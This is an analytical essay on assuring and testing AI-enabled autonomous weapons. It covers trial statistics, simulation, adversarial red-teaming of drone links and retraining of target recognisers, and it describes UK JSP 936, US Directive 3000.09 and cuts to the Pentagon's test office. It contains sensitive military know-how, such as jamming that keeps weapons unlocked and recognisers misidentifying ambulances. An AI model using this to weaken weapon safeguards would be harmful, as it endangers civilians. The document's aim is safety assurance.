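Most of the lost-link case concerns timers, locks and other conventional software. Engineers can trace a requirement for such software down to a few lines of code and a test. For example, "attack only approved lorries" leads to "lock the missile if the track breaks", which leads to "close the lock after half a second without a match", which can be coded and tested directly. Engineers can also trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves.

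The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges in JSP 936 that machine learning often breaks this chain in both directions at the level of detailed requirements. Nobody writes a rule for telling a launcher from a lorry loaded with pipes. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the recogniser usually gets the answer right, and no particular number stands for "launcher". If the recogniser mistakes a harvester for a launcher, engineers have no faulty line of code to correct. They can add photographs of harvesters and retrain it, but this may also change how it classifies every other vehicle.

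JSP 936 therefore requires the team to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement. The choice of photographs partly replaces detailed requirements. The team has to keep training, test and verification data apart, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the finished model. Where possible, the verification data should be collected separately. If the developers randomly divided 6,000 photographs of the same 12 launchers among the three sets, the recogniser could score very well on the verification photographs by memorising the paintwork of those 12 vehicles.

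The team can then define the operational design domain and measure performance across it. Three height ranges, four kinds of weather, three times of day and four landscapes make 144 combinations of conditions, so a programme of 100 flights can't cover them all. The team has to either argue that some combinations are alike or approve the recogniser for fewer of them.

A performance target needs a rate, a set of conditions and a level of confidence. An example is "detects at least 90% of launchers in daylight over farmland, with 95% confidence". JSP 936 ties the level of confidence to the ethical, safety, security and mission risk. A program that sorts old video could have a fairly loose target, while a network that steers a missile needs a much stricter one.

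JSP 936 also lets a team argue that the AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. This is sensible, because tired analysts make mistakes too and it would be unfair to expect perfection from the AI. But the force has to measure the analysts' error rate first. If they wrongly nominate 2% of vehicles and the AI wrongly nominates 1%, the team would need about 2,300 cases for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A lower error rate can also produce more mistakes if the AI checks more vehicles. Analysts who check 100 vehicles a day at 2% make two mistakes, while software that checks 500 at 1% makes five.

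JSP 936 forbids the use of AI if gaps in the evidence leave too much risk. For major and higher-risk systems, it also calls for a recorded argument that weighs AI against other approaches.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers jam the drone's link 100 times and it locks its weapons every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set that chance at 5%:

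*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3%. The drone's true failure rate may be far lower, but 100 trials are too few to show it. The testers need about 3,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000.

If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1 in 630, and the testers would need roughly 4,700 trials in total to get back to 1 in 1,000. Even a good system can fail the test, since a drone that fails once in 10,000 times still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. The team should decide beforehand how it will respond to a failure, because it will be tempted to call the failure a fluke and leave it out.

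The formula assumes independent trials. If the testers fly ten trials a day for ten days, and the day's weather and jammer position decide most of the results, the 100 trials may provide little more information than ten independent ones. Ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. Testers learn more from 100 trials if they spread them over different days, places, drones and jammers.

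The team can reduce the number of live trials by dividing the claim into parts that can be tested separately. Engineers can test the release lock's logic with every combination of inputs, so they don't need statistics for that part. They can run most radio trials without a missile. The team might then need only 20 missile firings, provided that they aren't used in the assurance case as proof of a very low failure rate.

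### What simulation adds

A simulator can cut the link to a missile at each tenth of a second of a 12-second flight, for every combination of 50 target positions and 20 wind conditions. That makes 120,000 runs, which 100 computers can finish in 20 minutes if each run takes a second. It can also put a school bus beside the target, which nobody would do in a live firing.

The results show how the simulated drone behaves. If the simulated radio goes silent as soon as jamming starts, but the real one keeps producing fragments of old messages for two seconds, all 120,000 runs contain the same error. A million runs without a failure would bound the failure rate in the simulator at 3 in a million, but the real drone's failure rate would still be unknown.

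The team should therefore write down the simulator's predictions before a set of live flights. Suppose it predicts that the weapons will lock 1.0 to 1.2 seconds after the jamming starts, and in flight they take 1.1 to 1.9 seconds. The drone meets a two-second limit, but the simulator is wrong about something, so its results for other cases deserve less trust. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse and mitigate any differences between the test environment and the operational one. It also warns that AI can respond to different features of artificial data than a person would. For example, a simulated launcher may look real to an analyst, while the recogniser identifies it by its unnaturally clean edges.

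Simulation is probably most useful for choosing live trials. If the simulated missile has the smallest margin when the link fails 6.9 seconds after launch, testers can cut the link at that moment in several live flights. They should keep these results separate from the results they put into the formula, because deliberately difficult trials don't measure how often the drone fails in ordinary use.

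### An enemy chooses the conditions

The calculation also assumes that conditions in the trials resemble those in service, and an enemy will try to make them differ. Suppose one jamming pattern in 10,000 makes the drone's radio freeze and keeps the weapons unlocked. Testers who try 3,000 random patterns have about a 74% chance of never finding it. An enemy who finds it can use it on every flight, which raises the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 100%.

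More random trials help very little with this. A force needs skilled testers who know the design, try to defeat it and change their methods when one fails. They can't give a failure rate, but they can report what they tried and how much effort they made, for example that five engineers with full access to the design spent six weeks looking for a way to keep the weapons unlocked. The assurance case should present their report next to the statistical result. It should also say which enemy equipment the testers imitated, because the evidence starts to go out of date when the enemy buys new equipment.

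### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's testing rules call for confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The rules apply regardless of how the department buys the weapon. Testing must include repeated cyber tests and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior".

After the initial operational tests, any change needs enough testing to ensure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and look for new operating states. If the drone gains a "follow convoy" mode, for instance, the Pentagon's test office can order tests of its behaviour in that mode. If the change alters the state table, the office may require new operational tests of the whole system.

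These rules work better for adding a new mode than for retraining a model. Retraining the recogniser might change how it classifies thousands of vehicles without changing any of the drone's modes or the moves between them. The general rule on safety features still applies, but its effect depends on which features the team has listed. If the list contains only the lock and the abort command, a retrained recogniser could pass even if it now mistakes ambulances for launchers. The list should include the recogniser's error rate on protected vehicles.

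Suppose a new model arrives every three weeks and testers can fly ten trials a day. They can complete 210 trials before the next version arrives, enough to show a failure rate below about 1.4%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 300 days, and by then the model would be 14 versions old. At these rates, testers cannot thoroughly test every update in live trials.

The pace of software changes may also increase. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on September 8. If AI writes more of the code, testers will have more changes to check.

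Keeping the monitors and locks separate from the recogniser eases the problem, because the old evidence for them still holds if the new recogniser connects to them in the same way. The team then has to retest only the recogniser, mostly on stored images, which takes minutes.

For such updates, the UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both old and new behaviour to catch catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. The model's overall score can rise even when this happens. Suppose the old recogniser gets 9,500 of 10,000 images right and the new one gets 9,560. The new version might have corrected 150 old mistakes and made 90 new ones. If 40 of the new mistakes involve ambulances, the force should reject the update despite the better score.

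Developers who see the score after every update will gradually fit the model to those 10,000 images, even if they never train it on them. A separate team should keep the images secret, report little more than pass or fail, and replace some of them every few months. A sensible rule might require only automated tests for a small software fix, those tests plus 30 flights for a retrained recogniser, and a full programme of live trials for a new target type or landscape. The unit also needs to keep the previous version ready so that it can reverse a bad update the same day.

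### The shrinking US test office

Directive 3000.09 leaves much of the retesting to the judgment of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently checks whether weapons work. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons testing, including those over M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests.

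On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he argued that the office had redundant functions that affected the Pentagon's ability to get the best systems to troops quickly. The plan cut the office's staffing by about 74% and its budget by almost 80%, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

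The cuts went ahead, but the Pentagon later restored some posts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists authorised civilian positions that add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The lawmakers' letter, also citing GAO, gives a starting figure of 126, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the cut at nearly 100 posts. The recovery has been uneven, with the cyber team at 9 of its original 10 positions, the land warfare team at 5 of 19 and the air warfare team at 6 of 14.

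The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, though GAO notes that several factors contributed. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. According to the lawmakers' letter, the office also ended contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages raw test data, and staff struggled without that data for about two months.

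For AI weapons, the biggest gap may be in rapid purchasing. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, which skips some of the usual purchasing steps. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110. GAO was also concerned that the armed services might use rapid pathways to avoid required testing. The directive's testing rules still apply to an autonomous weapon bought this way, but the service that wants the weapon may be the only body checking that the rules are followed.

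Congress has pushed back through the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In their letter, the lawmakers argue that GAO's audit shows the Pentagon isn't meeting this requirement. They add that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had neither justified the reorganisation nor provided the analysis of its effects that Congress had ordered.

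The office has also removed its annual reports from public view, and readers now need a Pentagon access card, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That worry is reasonable for future reports, but hiding old ones achieves little because adversaries have had years to copy them. POGO, a watchdog group, found the files still on the Pentagon's website in mid-August, without links to them, and has published copies. The law already lets the office classify sensitive findings if it also gives Congress an unclassified version.

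### Standard methods in the US, the UK and Europe

The White House wants more consistent testing. Its June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI, including methods for keeping systems secure in service. It also ordered a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance by the same date, and a plan by September 3 that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. None of these documents appeared to be public by early December. The agencies may still have delivered them, since the memorandum requires an internal review before publication and allows some of the methods to stay classified.

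Common test methods would help, because two suppliers' recognisers are hard to compare if each supplier chose its own test images. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it". A test office that has lost half its staff would have trouble applying even an excellent standard to 173 programmes.

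The memorandum also defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. This is more demanding than the British rule, which requires the AI to behave safely in such conditions. A team can demonstrate safe behaviour by showing that the recogniser stops nominating targets in fog. Showing that it still finds launchers in fog is much harder, and nobody can test every condition that the designers didn't intend. A specifier who has to meet the American definition should name the conditions and say how much performance may drop in each.

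The UK has a detailed policy but is still learning to apply it. In each of 17 defence organisations, a senior officer is responsible for AI and submits an annual statement backed by evidence that auditors can check. These officers don't test or certify systems themselves. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report based on the annual statements, describes the ministry's work on responsible AI as at a "formative stage". The ministry had not finished turning the policy into guidance for particular uses, and the most significant challenge was a shortage of qualified and experienced staff. The report is the ministry's assessment of its own organisations and gives no test results or number of rejected systems, so outsiders can't tell how often the process stops a bad system.

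The American arrangement is formally stronger because a legally independent office evaluates major weapons. The British rules cover more, including planning and recognition software that isn't a weapon. Both countries have too few people who can do the work.

Allies could save effort by accepting each other's test results, but that requires a common standard. According to JSP 936, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI in 2024, and ethical and technical compatibility between partners was still under discussion. The European Defence Agency's 2025 paper on trustworthiness offers guidance and scenarios rather than certificates. The EU's AI Act doesn't set a common standard either, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes. For now, a force that receives a partner's recogniser should ask for the test images,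 the operating limits and the list of known errors, and run its own trials where its terrain differs.

### Keeping watch in service

An approval reflects the drone and its surroundings as they were on the day of the tests. The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to monitor both the AI's performance and the environment, at a rate that suits the situation. The environment is easier to monitor. If tractors made up 5% of the vehicles in the test images and now make up 30% of the traffic, the unit has reason to recheck the recogniser before anyone sees it make a mistake.

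To monitor performance, the unit could run a weekly test with 20 known vehicles and apply its rule of withdrawing the recogniser if it misses more than four. If the recogniser still catches 90% of such vehicles, the unit will withdraw it needlessly in about 4% of weeks, or roughly twice a year. If the catch rate falls to 70%, the unit has about a three in four chance of withdrawing it in the first week. If the rate falls only to 80%, the chance is 37% each week. To detect small declines more reliably, the unit needs more test vehicles or should add up the results over several weeks.

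Unintended engagements are too rare to reveal faults quickly and too harmful to wait for. Near misses are much more common. Suppose the recogniser labels an air ambulance as an attack drone once in each of five units, and an officer catches the mistake each time. Each unit may assume its case was chance, but someone who sees all five reports will notice that they involve the same model version and the same type of helicopter.

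A useful report records the software version, the mode, the sensor data and the safeguard that prevented the harm. If the safeguard in every report is the same officer noticing the problem, the system has less protection than its designers thought. The Senate's draft defence bill would create a central repository for such reports, and the UK Ministry of Defence favours local AI officers who report incidents and pass on warnings. Reports also have to circulate quickly. The two Patriot shootings of friendly aircraft in 2003 were ten days apart, so a monthly summary could have arrived too late to prevent the second.

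People won't report their own near misses if they expect punishment. A force can promise not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report promptly, while still investigating recklessness. It also has to count flights, because if reports and flights both double in a month, the rate of reports per flight hasn't changed. A unit that reports nothing for a year may have stopped looking for near misses.

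Serious reports may lead the unit to withdraw a system, and someone then has to decide what evidence is needed to bring it back. The assurance case makes this easier, because it shows which claims depend on the part that changed:

| What changed | Evidence that no longer holds | Work before the drone flies armed again |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier fits a new radio | Time taken to notice a lost link | New jamming trials on the ground and in flight |
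| Developers retrain the recogniser | Error rates for each type of vehicle | Hidden test images and 30 flights |
| The enemy uses a new kind of jammer | Results of the attempts to beat the link | Trials against a copy of the jammer |
| The unit moves from farmland to a town | Empty fields and traffic speeds | A new case, possibly with no attacks allowed near houses |

The person who approves the drone's return shouldn't be the one who needs it for tomorrow's operation. Someone should also review the whole safety case at least once a year, because several small changes can together undermine a claim that none of them would undermine alone.

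### What delay costs

All this takes time, and people can die while they wait for a weapon that would have protected them. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, says the Pentagon has historically taken a long time to approve counter-drone weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that poor assurance can lead a force to use a system too late as well as too soon.

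Suppose attack drones kill two people a month across 20 bases, and testing a new interceptor takes ten months. If the interceptor would have stopped every attack, 20 people die because of the delay. A commander at one of those bases could fairly ask whether the last six months of testing justify 12 of those deaths.

But nobody knows whether the interceptor works until it is tested. If each base has a 2% chance a month of shooting down a friendly helicopter with 12 people on board, the expected loss across the 20 bases is almost five people a month, more than the drones were killing. Testing also protects the people who use the weapon, and might have helped the soldiers whose M16s malfunctioned in Vietnam. GAO warned that cuts to the test office raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", including in their effectiveness.

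The better reply to the commander is to approve a narrow use early. After three months, the tests might support using the interceptor in closed airspace, against objects with the speed and size of an attack drone. Six people would have died by then. If the restricted version stops three quarters of the attacks over the remaining seven months, three or four more would die, for a total of about 10 instead of 20. The force could then widen the permitted use as evidence comes in.

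This only works if units keep to the restrictions and there are enough testers to produce useful evidence in three months. In its December 2025 review of test policy, GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven. According to the lawmakers' letter, the review found that the policies for the Pentagon's main purchasing routes largely left out involving testers early. Testers who join a project at the start can find a bad radio while it is still cheap to replace, so a force that wants faster approvals may need to hire more of them.

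The case for quick approval is also much weaker for weapons that aren't urgently needed. The patrol drone can still film the road if it stays unarmed for another six months, and the force may have other ways to attack a launcher. Nightly attacks on a base are a good reason for an early, restricted approval, but they don't justify approving a drone that hunts lorries near a village just as quickly.
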